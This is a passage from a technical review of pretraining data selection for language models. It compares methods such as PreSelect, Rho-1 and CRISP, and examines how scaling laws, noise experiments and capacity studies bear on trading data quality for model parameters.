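Scoring the pool took the most compute. If one unit is the compute needed to run the small model over a billion tokens, training the general model took 9 units, scoring the pool took 48, and training the large model on the selected text took 25. The total of 82 units was a fifth of the 412 needed to train the large model to the same loss on random text.

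PreSelect, a method from Shum and colleagues, scores documents using models that other people have already trained. Their hypothesis is that if better models have lower loss on a document, the document is also good for teaching the abilities the benchmarks measure. They ranked six Llama models, with between 7 and 65 billion parameters, by average benchmark score. A document's score is the share of model pairs in which the higher-ranked model has the lower loss. Six models form 15 pairs, so a document scores 0.8 if the higher-ranked model has the lower loss in 12 of them.

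Running six large models over an entire pool would take far too much compute, so Shum and colleagues scored a sample of 900,000 documents and trained a fastText classifier to distinguish about 200,000 of the best from about 200,000 of the worst. They then used the classifier to filter the rest of the pool. By a rough estimate, scoring the sample took as much compute as training a 1-billion-parameter model on 30 billion tokens, but it only has to be done once. The hypothesis also depends on a clean ranking of models. In early trials with models from different families, the selected text was no better than random text, which Shum and colleagues attribute to noise in the benchmark scores.

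Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *RHO-1*, select individual tokens instead of documents. A reference model first learns from a small body of good text. For each token, they then compute an excess loss:

excess loss = loss of the model in training − loss of the reference model.

Only the 60% or 70% of tokens with the highest excess loss affect the training update, though the model still reads the others as context. Excess loss is high for tokens that the reference model has learned to predict and the model being trained hasn't. It is low for tokens that both models predict well and for tokens that neither can predict, such as a random serial number.

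This method assumes that the reference model has already learned what the developer wants the other model to learn. For mathematics, Lin and colleagues trained the reference model on half a billion tokens, some of them written by OpenAI's GPT models, so the selection relied partly on larger models. Their reference model was as large as the model being trained, so scoring adds about a third to the compute needed for one pass over the text. Ignoring a token's loss saves little compute, because the model still has to process the token.

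### Which saving each result shows

Most of the published results compare models of the same size.

| Method | Result | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| fastText filter from DataComp-LM | A 1-billion-parameter model did almost as well with 30 billion selected tokens as with 300 billion unselected ones | Tokens and compute |
| DSIR | A model scored 2 points higher on GLUE than with random text, at equal size and tokens | None measured |
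| Perplexity | A 3-billion-parameter model matched the baseline with 1.45 times fewer tokens | Tokens and compute |
| CoLoR-Filter | A 1.2-billion-parameter model predicted books as well with 1.5 billion selected tokens as with 25 billion random ones | Tokens and compute |
| PreSelect | A 1-billion-parameter model did better with 30 billion selected tokens than with 300 billion unselected ones | Tokens and compute |
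| Rho-1 | A 7-billion-parameter model nearly matched a rival of the same size with 15 billion mathematical tokens against 500 billion | Tokens |
| CRISP | A 1.3-billion-parameter model beat one with 6.7 billion on science questions | Parameters, tokens and compute |

Data selection can save many more tokens than compute. In the case shown, which targeted books, CoLoR-Filter reduced tokens by a factor of 17 but compute by a factor of only 5. When the target was a set of benchmark tasks, the factors were about 8 and 2.7. Stricter selection raised the token savings to 25 for books and 11 for the benchmarks, but required scoring more text for every document kept.

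The Rho-1 figure comes from the least controlled comparison. Rho-1 started from Mistral, a strong public model that already averaged 52.0% on nine mathematics tests. Training on 15 billion more tokens raised this average to 55.8% with ordinary training and to 66.2% with token selection. DeepSeekMath, the comparison model trained on 500 billion mathematical tokens, averaged 68.4%. The 10.4-point gain over ordinary training is good evidence for token selection, but the ratio of 15 to 500 partly reflects what Mistral had already learned. The saving is also in continued pre-training rather than in training a model from scratch.

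PreSelect's tenfold reduction in training compute does not reduce the compute needed to run the model. Shum and colleagues also trained larger models, which allows a rough comparison between data selection and model size. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 90 billion selected tokens averaged 34.0%, while a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion unselected tokens averaged 34.7%. Selection almost made up for the threefold difference in size, even though the larger model was trained on slightly more text.

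Kim and colleagues trained every model on 70 billion tokens, so their experiments allow a better estimate. They aimed their filter at seven benchmarks and took the text from FineWeb-Edu, a web collection already filtered for educational value. Models with 1.34 and 3.33 billion parameters averaged 59.1% and 62.8% on the benchmarks when trained on random text from this collection. With selected text, the smaller model averaged 61.9%. Interpolating between the two random-text scores gives it an equivalent size of about 2.6 billion parameters, a multiplier of 2.0. The multiplier for DSIR with the same target is 1.3.

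A multiplier of 2.0 over a fairly strong baseline is a substantial saving in parameters. But the filter took its target words from the benchmarks, and Kim and colleagues regard the gains as an upper limit on what matching words can achieve. On four other benchmarks, the smaller model improved by 0.8 points, which is within the variation between training runs. With text selected by DSIR, it scored 1.5 points lower than with random text.

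CRISP reduces the number of parameters needed by even more, about a factor of five, but only on a single benchmark. Grangier and colleagues used practice questions from the ARC science exams as the target. Training on those questions doesn't by itself explain the result, because fine-tuning an ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter model on them did not improve its score on the easier part of ARC. Counting only training time, CRISP reached the ordinary models' best ARC scores about 30 times faster. On MMLU, a broader test of academic knowledge, the speedup was 7 times.

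### Why quality depends on the target

The perplexity experiments suggest that the quality of a text depends partly on what the model is for, although developers often describe selection as keeping high-quality text. After training on the selected half of the Pile, a 1-billion-parameter model was worse at predicting other text from the Pile, with a perplexity of 8.5 instead of 7.8, yet it scored higher on benchmarks. Ankner and colleagues did not start from a reference text, but they chose the perplexity range by its benchmark scores, so the benchmarks were their target in practice. Some abilities still got worse. The 3-billion-parameter model's score for symbolic problem solving fell from 4.9 to 2.9, while its overall average rose.

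When developers do name a target, the text selected for it can make a model worse at other tasks. Grangier and colleagues used CRISP with correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics and programming problems as the target. Accuracy on that task rose from 62.2% to 70.1%, but accuracy on the easier ARC questions fell from 58.4% to 42.4%. Combining three targets worked better overall and improved every task compared with ordinary text, though ARC improved less than when it was the only target. Xie and colleagues tested each of eight targets on each of eight tasks, and found that choosing the worst target for each task lowered accuracy by 6% on average.

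A general-purpose model has no single target task, so developers choose a substitute. GPT-3's filter selected text similar to Wikipedia and books. *DsDm* (2024), which compares several targeted methods, describes those methods' recommended targets for general models as "intuitively high-quality data sources". But Li and colleagues found that human judgments of quality were of limited use for finding good training text.

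The text that PreSelect chose contained about nine times as much Wikipedia as a random sample, but also about seven times as much from a large fan-fiction site and from a site for erotic stories. Few people would call all of that high-quality. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from a novel, a model trained on this text scored 23.5%. A model trained on random text scored 19.0%, and one trained on text selected for educational value scored slightly lower, at 18.2%, although it did much better than the random-text model on science questions. Shum and colleagues did not test whether the fiction caused the difference, but it seems likely to have helped.

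Some text, such as garbled characters or repeated menus, is useless for almost any purpose, so developers can remove it without thinking much about what the model will be used for. It is harder to decide whether to keep readable text that helps with some tasks but not others.

One way to avoid those decisions is to select for variety. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses no reference text and gives a document a high score if its embedding points in a direction that is rare among the documents already chosen. The method still implicitly aims for even coverage of whatever differences the embedding captures. The gains were modest. A 1.1-billion-parameter model averaged 47.7% on seven benchmarks with random text, 48.2% when the method kept half of the pool, and 48.9% when it kept 40%.

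Ma and colleagues also found that the DataComp-LM filter discards so much text about programming that models trained on its output predicted code less well than models trained on their more varied selection. Shum and colleagues, however, found that the same filter improved code prediction compared with random text. So the filter may not harm code prediction, but a developer who cares about programming could probably do better with another target.

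A page's value also depends on whether a developer can repair it. In *DataOrchestra*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to select which passages to drop, keep unchanged, or send to other models for cleaning and rewriting. Many passages that an ordinary filter would reject can be repaired, so the method drops only those with nothing worth saving. Models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters scored higher on average across 11 benchmarks when trained on the resulting text than when trained on text from several methods that only filter, edit or rewrite. However, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote some of that text, so the gains can't be credited to selection alone.

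## What do scaling laws say about trading data quality for parameters?

Most published tests of selection methods compare models of equal size, so they measure how many training tokens better text saves. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts loss from a model's size and its number of training tokens, and it can translate that saving into parameters. Some researchers have added text quality as a third input, but their experiments support trading quality for tokens much better than trading quality for parameters.

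### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues published the best-known scaling law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and found that the loss roughly follows

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can be certain how a text will continue. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and it shrinks as N grows. The third is the extra loss from training on too few tokens, and it shrinks as D grows. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the constants as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

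"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" examines how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between parameters and tokens. It concludes that the two should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. The paper tests this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion. Chinchilla processed about four times as many tokens and scored 67.6% on the MMLU test of academic knowledge, against Gopher's 60.0%. It could therefore replace a model four times its size by training for longer on text from nearly the same mix of sources.

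The ratio of 20 gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that developers often train small models on far more text than this ratio calls for, because a small model is cheaper to run after training.

### A lower limit on loss for each model size

The simplest way to add quality to the formula is through effective tokens. Suppose that each token of selected text teaches a model as much as q tokens of ordinary text. The formula then becomes

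L = E + A / N^α + B / (qD)^β.

As q grows, the last term approaches zero, but the other two stay the same. A model with N parameters therefore cannot reach a loss below E + A/N^α, however good its training text is. Under this assumption, better text lets the model approach that limit with fewer tokens, but longer training on fresh ordinary text could lower the loss just as far.

Take a model with 1 billion parameters that has to match one with 2 billion, where both train on 20 billion tokens. With the constants above, the size term is 0.354 for the smaller model and 0.280 for the larger one. The data term is 0.536 for both. To make up the difference of 0.074, better text has to lower the smaller model's data term to 0.462. The number of effective tokens must therefore rise by a factor of

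(0.536 / 0.462)^(1/0.28) ≈ 1.7.

The size term of a 10-billion-parameter model is only 0.162. Matching that model would require lowering the data term by 0.192, to 0.344, which takes about 4.9 times as many effective tokens.

Both matches are much harder when the models train for longer. At 2 trillion tokens, the data term has already fallen to 0.148, so better text can lower the loss by less. The small model can still match the 2-billion-parameter model, but only if its text is worth about 12 times as many tokens. It can't match the 10-billion-parameter model, because its loss would have to fall by 0.192, which is more than the entire data term. Even with that term at zero, the small model's loss would be 2.04, compared with 2.00 for the larger model.

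These figures are sensitive to the constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a chart and found that the published constants fit them badly, partly because the original fitting procedure had stopped too early and partly because the constants were rounded. Rounding an exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 changes the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The published constants also implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model of Chinchilla's size, although Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20. The new estimates are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658, which are consistent with the ratio of 20.

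The table gives the factor by which better text would have to multiply the effective tokens of the 1-billion-parameter model.

| Tokens for each model | Larger model | Original constants | Re-estimated constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 2 billion parameters | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 20 billion | 10 billion parameters | 4.9 | 9.1 |
| 2 trillion | 2 billion parameters | 12 | impossible |
| 2 trillion | 10 billion parameters | impossible | impossible |

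With the re-estimated constants, the data term is almost zero at 2 trillion tokens, so better data cannot make up for even a doubling of model size.

The formula also limits how much smaller a replacement can be. At the compute-optimal split, moving a little compute from tokens to parameters leaves the loss unchanged. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives this condition, which amounts to

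αA / N^α = βB / D^β.

Suppose a model that satisfies it has N parameters, and a smaller model with perfect text has n. The smaller model has no data term, so its size term must equal the sum of the larger model's two terms. Solving for the ratio gives

N / n = (1 + α/β)^(1/α),

which is about 7 with the re-estimated constants and about 10 with the original ones. So perfect text could at best replace a compute-optimal model with one about a seventh of its size. The possible saving is smaller if the larger model also trained for longer than is compute-optimal, as many recent models do. For a 10-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, the ratio falls to 2.7.

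### How far to trust the limit

Any formula in which quality only multiplies the number of tokens has such a limit, because a model trained on excellent text can then do no better than it would with unlimited ordinary text. But where the limit falls depends on the formula and how well it extrapolates. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of at most 500 billion tokens, so the figures for 2 trillion tokens are well outside the fitted range. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the Chinchilla formula's predictions get worse as the predicted runs move further in compute from the fitted ones. In *Skaling* (2026), a formula in which the effects of size and tokens interact had about half the error on one large set of runs, both within the fitted range and for longer training.

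A more important assumption is that quality affects only the data term. This is plausible when selection removes noise or duplicates, because the remaining text is of the same kind. It is less plausible when selection aims at a target unlike the pool, such as office email. As Wang and colleagues argue, selection can then improve the best result a model can reach, so a small model might go below the limit that applies to ordinary text. It might also do so if irrelevant text uses up some of its capacity, since removing that text would shrink the size term too.

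A DatologyAI result in *BeyondWeb* suggests that the limit does not apply directly to benchmarks. The company's 1-billion-parameter model, trained on a trillion tokens of improved text, scored higher than an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama. Yet the scaling law with the re-estimated constants predicts a loss of 2.15 for the larger model and no lower than 2.17 for the smaller one. With the original constants, the smaller model could match the larger one's loss if each improved token was as useful as about 5.7 ordinary ones, which is close to the factor of 7.7 that the company measured at 8 billion parameters. But neither set of constants was estimated from DatologyAI's models, some of the improved text was synthetic, and the company compared the models by accuracy on 14 benchmarks, not by loss on web text.

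### Measuring quality by adding noise

Testing the effective-token formula requires text of known quality. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, made some by damaging clean text on purpose. Their formula describes quality by a number Q, which is 1 for clean text and falls toward 0 as the text gets worse:

L(N, D, Q) = E + A / N^α + B / (D^β Q^γ).

The exponent γ describes how strongly quality affects the loss. Q is the share of training examples that are undamaged, so damaging a quarter of the examples gives a Q of 0.75.

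They ran the experiment on two tasks. In English-to-German translation, they blanked out half of the tokens in each damaged example. In next-token prediction on web text, they replaced half of the tokens with random ones. For each task, they used three amounts of text and seven levels of quality between 1.0 and 0.5, and ran each combination three times, for 63 runs per task. The largest training sets had about 147 million tokens for translation and 10 billion for web text.

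Loss rose steadily as quality fell, and γ came out at about 0.17 for translation and 0.40 for web text. Subramanyam and colleagues take values below 1 as a sign that models tolerate moderate damage well. However, γ does not by itself give the number of effective tokens. Since

D^β × Q^γ = (D × Q^(γ/β))^β,

the exponent that matters is γ/β. It is about 0.7 for translation, so a training set with half of its examples damaged is worth about 62% as many clean tokens. For web text it is almost exactly 1, so a half-damaged set is worth half as many. In other words, the damaged web text taught the model next to nothing, which is hardly a sign of robustness.

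The experiment shows reasonably well how quality trades against tokens, but it cannot measure the trade against parameters. Each task used only one model size, about 133 million parameters for translation and a similarly small model for web text. The fit therefore gives no values for A and α, and the constant E absorbs the effect of size. Subramanyam and colleagues write that "higher-quality data can substantially reduce model size", but that conclusion comes from the formula they assumed.

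Their results for web text also hint that the formula is incomplete. If noise only reduces the number of effective tokens, its effect should shrink by a factor of about 2.5 each time the training set grows tenfold. The table compares this prediction with the measured effect of damaging half the examples.

| Training tokens | Measured rise in loss | Rise predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.30 | 0.31 |
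| 1 billion | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 10 billion | 0.09 | 0.05 |

At 10 billion tokens, noise did nearly twice as much harm as predicted. The three repeats differed by less than 0.01, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap. Perhaps a model trained on noisy text learns to predict noise, and more noisy text won't correct that. If so, cleaning the text would lower the limit itself and make quality a better substitute for size than the formula implies. But this is only one data point, and the fit is slightly off elsewhere too. Artificial noise is also only a rough approximation of the difference between a dull web page and a useful one.

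### Estimating quality from the text itself

Chang and colleagues did vary model size. They trained over 200 models, with between 25 million and 1.5 billion parameters, on random web text, selected web text, and selected text with synthetic text added. They calculated effective tokens as

D_q = D × exp(c₁ × diversity + c₂ × syntheticity).

Diversity is the size of the text after compression with the program gzip, divided by its original size. Repetitive text compresses well, so it has low diversity. Syntheticity is the inverse of the text's perplexity under Llama-2 7B chat, so text is highly "synthetic" if that model predicts it well. Chang and colleagues put D_q into a formula with the same form as Chinchilla's, but their formula predicts average accuracy on eight commonsense reasoning benchmarks rather than loss.

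The predicted and actual accuracies had a correlation of 0.83, but Chang and colleagues calculated it on data they had used to fit the formula, and some of the correlation must come from larger models being more accurate. They tried four versions of the effective-token formula. The best explained 45% of the variation in accuracy, and the others explained between 19% and 35%.

The fitted constants are hard to believe. c₁ is −12.8, which means that text counts for less the more diverse it is. When Chang and colleagues went from 90% of the random text to all of it, measured diversity fell from 0.463 to 0.364. According to the formula, each token should have counted for 3.6 times as much, but average accuracy across the seven model sizes barely changed, going from 41.7% to 41.6%. Syntheticity hardly matters in the fit. With c₂ at 0.64, going from the least to the most synthetic training set changes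 the number of effective tokens by only about 7%.

The underlying runs also have problems. Every model trained for 100,000 steps, or about 105 billion tokens, whatever the size of its training set, so D in this fit is the amount of distinct text, not the number of tokens processed. The smallest sets had 250 million tokens, so models would have gone through them about 400 times. A 500-million-parameter model reached a loss of 0.03 on one of these sets but 17 on text it had not seen, which means it had memorized the set. Two of the results for 25-million-parameter models on random text match results for synthetic text in every figure, and are probably copying errors.

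The accuracies are more informative than the formula. The equivalent sizes below come from comparing models trained on the full random set with models trained on the full selected set, using the same interpolation as for the Enron emails.

| Parameters | Random text | Selected text | Equivalent size on random text | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 million | 38.7% | 41.9% | 180 million | 2.4 |
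| 125 million | 40.9% | 42.9% | 250 million | 2.0 |
| 350 million | 43.8% | 45.6% | 600 million | 1.7 |
| 500 million | 45.1% | 46.5% | 820 million | 1.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.2% | 48.8% | above 1.5 billion | unknown |

The two smallest sizes are missing because the 50-million-parameter model did worse than the 25-million one on random text, which leaves no sensible curve to interpolate. All the models processed the same number of tokens, so this compares data quality directly with model size. A 350-million-parameter model trained on selected text beat a 500-million-parameter model trained on random text, 45.6% to 45.1%.

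These multipliers are somewhat uncertain because accuracy often moved by about a point between neighboring runs. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 90% of the random text scored 49.2%, higher than the model of the same size trained on selected text. Chang and colleagues also used DSIR to select text that resembled the benchmarks they tested the models on, so the multipliers are probably higher than they would be for a general-purpose model.

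### Which way better text shifts the compute-optimal split

Better text changes how a developer should divide compute between parameters and tokens. With effective tokens in the formula, the best model size for a training budget C is

N_opt = (αA q^β / βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)).

Since α and β are nearly equal, N_opt grows roughly as the square root of q. If each token is worth four of the old ones, the best model for the same compute is about twice as large and trained on about half as many tokens. The number of tokens per parameter falls from about 20 to about 5.

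This result is about getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of compute, so it does not contradict the idea that better text can replace a larger model. A developer can instead keep the loss fixed and reduce something else. The table shows the options for text with a q of 4, using the re-estimated constants.

| Goal | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with ordinary text | 2 billion | 40 billion | 4.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.37 |
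| Same loss with the least compute | 2 billion | 10 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.37 |
| Same loss with half the parameters | 1 billion | 24 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 2.37 |
| Lowest loss with the same compute | 4 billion | 20 billion | 4.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.25 |

The model that reaches the old loss with the least compute is the same size as before, so the whole saving is in tokens. This is true for any q because the data term at the compute-optimal split is always α/β times the size term, so each loss corresponds to one model size. To get a smaller model, the developer has to depart from that split and train on more tokens. Here that raises compute modestly, from 1.2 × 10²⁰ to 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations, which is still far below the baseline.

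There is some evidence that real text behaves this way. The developers of DeepSeek LLM, a family of open models from 2024, worked out the best split between parameters and tokens for several training sets. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the best split had fewer tokens per parameter when the text was of higher quality. The DeepSeek developers explained that good text tends to be more logical and, after enough training, easier to predict.

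Pandey (2024), in *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws*, studied predictability by generating text in six artificial languages from random grammar rules of increasing complexity. For each language, Pandey trained models of six sizes, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, on up to 100 million tokens, and fitted the Chinchilla formula to the results. The more complex a language was, the less gzip could compress it, and the more the best split of compute favored tokens over parameters. The fitted exponents imply that, with ten times as much compute, the model should be 3.6 times as large for the simplest language but only 1.6 times as large for the most complex. The shift also appeared when Pandey kept the vocabulary the same size, and it disappeared when the languages differed in their rules but compressed about equally well.

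Pandey's result agrees with DeepSeek's if better text is more predictable. But text can be easy to compress without being good. A page that repeats one line a thousand times compresses extremely well. The fits are also shaky, because four of the five published ones have a negative E, including one of −1,693, and E is supposed to be the loss of a perfect predictor, which can't be below zero. The largest model had at most one training token for every 14 parameters, which is very far from normal practice.

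Hoffmann and colleagues had earlier concluded that the best split does not depend on the text. They repeated part of their analysis on other data and found an exponent for model size of 0.50 on C4, a cleaned web collection, and 0.53 on computer code. Code is easier to compress than ordinary language, so this small difference is in the direction Pandey would expect. Differences between fitting methods can be much larger. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that, for Gopher's training compute, the work of Hoffmann and colleagues gives a best size of 40 billion parameters on one web collection and 73 billion on C4. These two figures come from different methods, so the gap between them is little evidence that the text matters.

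More recent evidence also points to a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports that the best ratio was about 10 to 12 tokens per parameter for every data selection method, with no clear trend as compute grew. The effective-token formula instead predicts that the best method's ratio should have been about half that of a strong existing filter, because the method needed 2.1 times less compute.

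If the ratio is constant, better text must reduce the size term as well as the data term. A 2.1-fold saving in compute would then mean about 1.45 times fewer parameters and 1.45 times fewer tokens, even for a developer who always uses the compute-optimal split. This result is therefore more encouraging than DeepSeek's for replacing larger models with better data. It's unclear why the two differ, but one possibility is that selecting text for particular tasks reduces the parameters needed as well as the tokens, while general cleaning mostly saves tokens.

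### Can selection change an exponent?

So far, better text has multiplied the number of effective tokens by a constant, so the saving is the same factor at every scale. If data selection could raise the exponent β instead, the saving would grow with the amount of training.

*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is possible in principle. It analyzes a perceptron, a simple classifier that separates two groups of points with a flat boundary. One perceptron, the teacher, labels random points, and another, the student, learns from them. When the points are chosen at random, the student's error falls in inverse proportion to their number, because each new point is less likely to add information about the boundary. Selection keeps the points closest to the boundary, which are the hardest to classify and the most informative.

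The result depends on how strict the selection is. If the student always learns from the same fraction of the pool, the error falls quickly at first and then at the ordinary rate, so selection improves a constant but not the exponent. If the fraction shrinks in the right way as the pool grows, the error can fall exponentially. Sorscher and colleagues saw signs of the same pattern in neural networks that classify images. They also found that when data is scarce, a student learns more from easy examples than from hard ones.

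Ever-stricter selection has a practical limit, because the pool must grow faster than the training set. Keeping 1% of even DataComp-LM's 240 trillion tokens leaves only 2.4 trillion. A developer can repeat the selected text, but *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) shows that repeated tokens are worth less than fresh ones, and their total value has a ceiling in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026).

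Strict selection can also do harm. Ayed and Hayou (2023) argue in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* that methods that score each example separately and keep the best tend to do worse than random choice when they keep 30% of the data or less. Strict selection changes the mix of examples, so the model learns a somewhat different task from the one it will face. Selecting more data in the same way does not correct this error. As a partial remedy, they fill about a tenth of the training set with randomly chosen examples.

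This objection is weaker for language models because it assumes that the model will be tested on the same mix of examples as the original pool. Developers usually want a different mix, with less text like cookie notices. The DataComp-LM filter kept only 10% of its pool and still improved benchmark scores considerably. Ayed and Hayou's argument still applies to text that a filter discards by mistake, such as text about programming.

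There is little evidence that language models benefit from stricter data selection at larger scales. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) varied model size, training length and the share of text kept, and found no clear trend in the best share to keep after accounting for noise. However, the experiment varied compute rather than the size of the data pool, so it tests Sorscher and colleagues' prediction only indirectly.

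Experiments with noise mostly suggest that data quality changes the constant rather than the exponent. Subramanyam and colleagues obtained a fairly good fit with the same β at every level of noise, apart from the discrepancy at 10 billion tokens. They also cite Bansal and colleagues (2022), who found that moderate noise shifts the curve for translation without changing its exponent.

The content of the text may matter more than the noise in it. DeepSeek's developers reported a higher exponent for model size with better text, not just a lower ratio of tokens to parameters. In particle physics, *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) found that adding new kinds of simulated particle jets to the pre-training data raised the best exponent for dataset size from about 0.48 to 0.78. That shift favors more data over larger models, opposite to DeepSeek's result,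 and it's unclear how much it applies to text.

A higher β would help less with replacing parameters than it seems. A small model would approach its limit with less data, but the limit would still be E + A/N^α. The perceptron theory does not cover that limit, because its student has the same form as the teacher and can learn the teacher's rule perfectly with enough examples. Only a change in E, A or α would lower the limit for a small model. DeepSeek's result does not settle whether better data causes such a change, because the exponent for model size is β/(α+β), which rises if β goes up or α goes down. Pandey fitted a separate α for each language and found that it fell from 1.05 to 0.56 as the languages became more complex, but those fits are too unreliable to apply to real text.

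## Does irrelevant text use up a small model's capacity?

If irrelevant text takes up part of a small model's capacity, training on selected text instead could bring the model's loss below the limit for its size. This explanation assumes that the model's capacity is small enough to run out, and that irrelevant text uses it up rather than only slowing down training. Yu and colleagues' explanation of their email results makes the same assumptions.

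### How many facts fit in a model

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured capacity with invented facts. They generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people, choosing each person's gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random. A model can't work out such facts from anything else it has learned, so it has to store them.

A fact chosen from n equally likely options contains log₂ n bits of information. A birth city, chosen from 200, contains 7.6 bits, and a birth date, chosen from 67,200, contains 16. A full biography contains 47.6 bits, plus a few for the name. The amount a model has stored is the information in the fact minus the model's remaining loss on it, measured in bits. For example, a model that gives the correct city a probability of one quarter has a loss of 2 bits, so it has stored 5.6 of the 7.6 bits. Allen-Zhu and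 Li ignored the loss on stock phrases, added up the stored bits for all the people, and divided by the number of parameters.

When the training text mentioned each fact 1,000 times, models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored about 2 bits per parameter, and never more than 2.3. With 100 mentions, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. Depth and width made little difference. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, the models could use the stored facts to answer most questions about the other half.

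At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters can store 200 million bits. A person's name and six facts take about 53 bits, so the model has room for about 3.8 million people, or 23 million facts. With only 100 mentions of each fact, the model would store about half as many. A model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks.

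In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found a higher capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter, for random strings of tokens. Even at that rate, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens can store only one bit per 520 tokens. Such a model can't keep most of the details in its training text, so it matters which ones it keeps.

### Mixing in junk

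To test the effect of irrelevant text, Allen-Zhu and Li added biographies of 100 million other people, which made up seven eighths of the tokens. The table shows how many bits of useful knowledge the models stored per parameter, calculated from the reported loss factors. Training length is relative to the run in the first row.

| Mentions of each useful fact | Other text | Training length | Bits per parameter |
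|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | None | 10 | 2 |
| 100 | Junk | 8 | 0.05 |
| 300 | Junk | 24 | 0.3 |
| 600 | Junk | 48 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | Junk | 80 | 0.8 |
| 100 | Junk, with useful text marked | 8 | 0.5 |
| 300 | Junk, with useful text marked | 24 | 1 |
| 100 | Biographies of the same 1,000 people, repeated | 8 | 1 |

With 100 mentions of each fact, junk reduced the useful knowledge the models stored by a factor of 20. It did this mainly by slowing down the learning of useful facts, not by filling the models up. On average, each junk person came up fewer than twice in training, and Allen-Zhu and Li note that the models learned almost nothing about them. With three times as many mentions of each useful fact, the reduction shrank to a factor of 3. Most of the effect therefore belongs in the data term of a scaling law, so removing junk is not equivalent to having 20 times as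 many parameters. Some of the effect may be permanent, because even after 1,000 mentions the models stored less than half as much as they did without junk. It's unclear whether still longer training would close that gap.

The only harm from repetitive text was longer training. A model soon learns all the facts in the biographies of 1,000 people, and seeing them again hardly changes it. By the same logic, a cookie notice that appears on a million websites wastes training compute but uses little of the model's capacity, while a million product pages, each with a different serial number, could use more.

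Adding a special token to the start of each useful document reduced the loss of capacity from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to writing "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph. The token helped even though the model was not told in advance which source was useful.

Developers have tried the same remedy on real text, with much smaller gains. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each page's web address before its text for most of the training run, which sped up pre-training by up to 33%. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that only detailed labels helped. A model given detailed labels of each document's subject matter did better after 80 billion tokens than an ordinary model did after 100 billion. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages and found that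 labels helped with long prompts but not with short ones, perhaps because a short prompt has too few clues to its source. All of these gains reduce the tokens and compute needed to train a model of a fixed size.

The factor of 20 is probably specific to this experiment. A sequel, *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1* (2025), used the same kind of biographies but left out the junk text because mixing it in has "subtle stochastic effects" that can depend heavily on how the rare samples are formatted.

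### Sudden thresholds

Random biographies are unusual junk text because a model can learn almost nothing from them. Ordinary web text has patterns that a model can keep learning while it has spare capacity. Gu and colleagues (2025) therefore mixed invented biographies with web text in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, and varied the size of the model and the share of biographies.

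Models below a critical size learned very few of the biographies, while models above it learned most of them. The share of biographies in the mixture had a similar threshold, below which even much longer training barely helped. This result is better evidence of competition for capacity than the experiment with random junk, where longer training recovered much of the loss.

Gu and colleagues explain the jumps by how training divides up a model. Suppose a model with M parameters uses m of them for web text, and its loss on that text is C + A/m^α. One more parameter lowers this loss by about

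αA / m^(α+1).

Training minimizes the total loss, so it should use that parameter for a biography only if the biography appears often enough that storing it lowers the total by more. Before the model has learned any biographies, m is about equal to M, so the lowest frequency at which a fact is worth storing is proportional to 1/M^(α+1). Every invented person appears equally often, so their biographies all become worth storing at the same point.

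This rule lets us compare the effects of selecting data and adding parameters. If α is 0.35, as in the re-estimated Chinchilla formula, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 22 times as rare. If selection removes two thirds of the web text, the facts it keeps become three times as frequent, which helps the model learn them as much as having about 2.3 times as many parameters would. This equivalence holds only for those facts, and the model may get worse at whatever the discarded text would have taught it.

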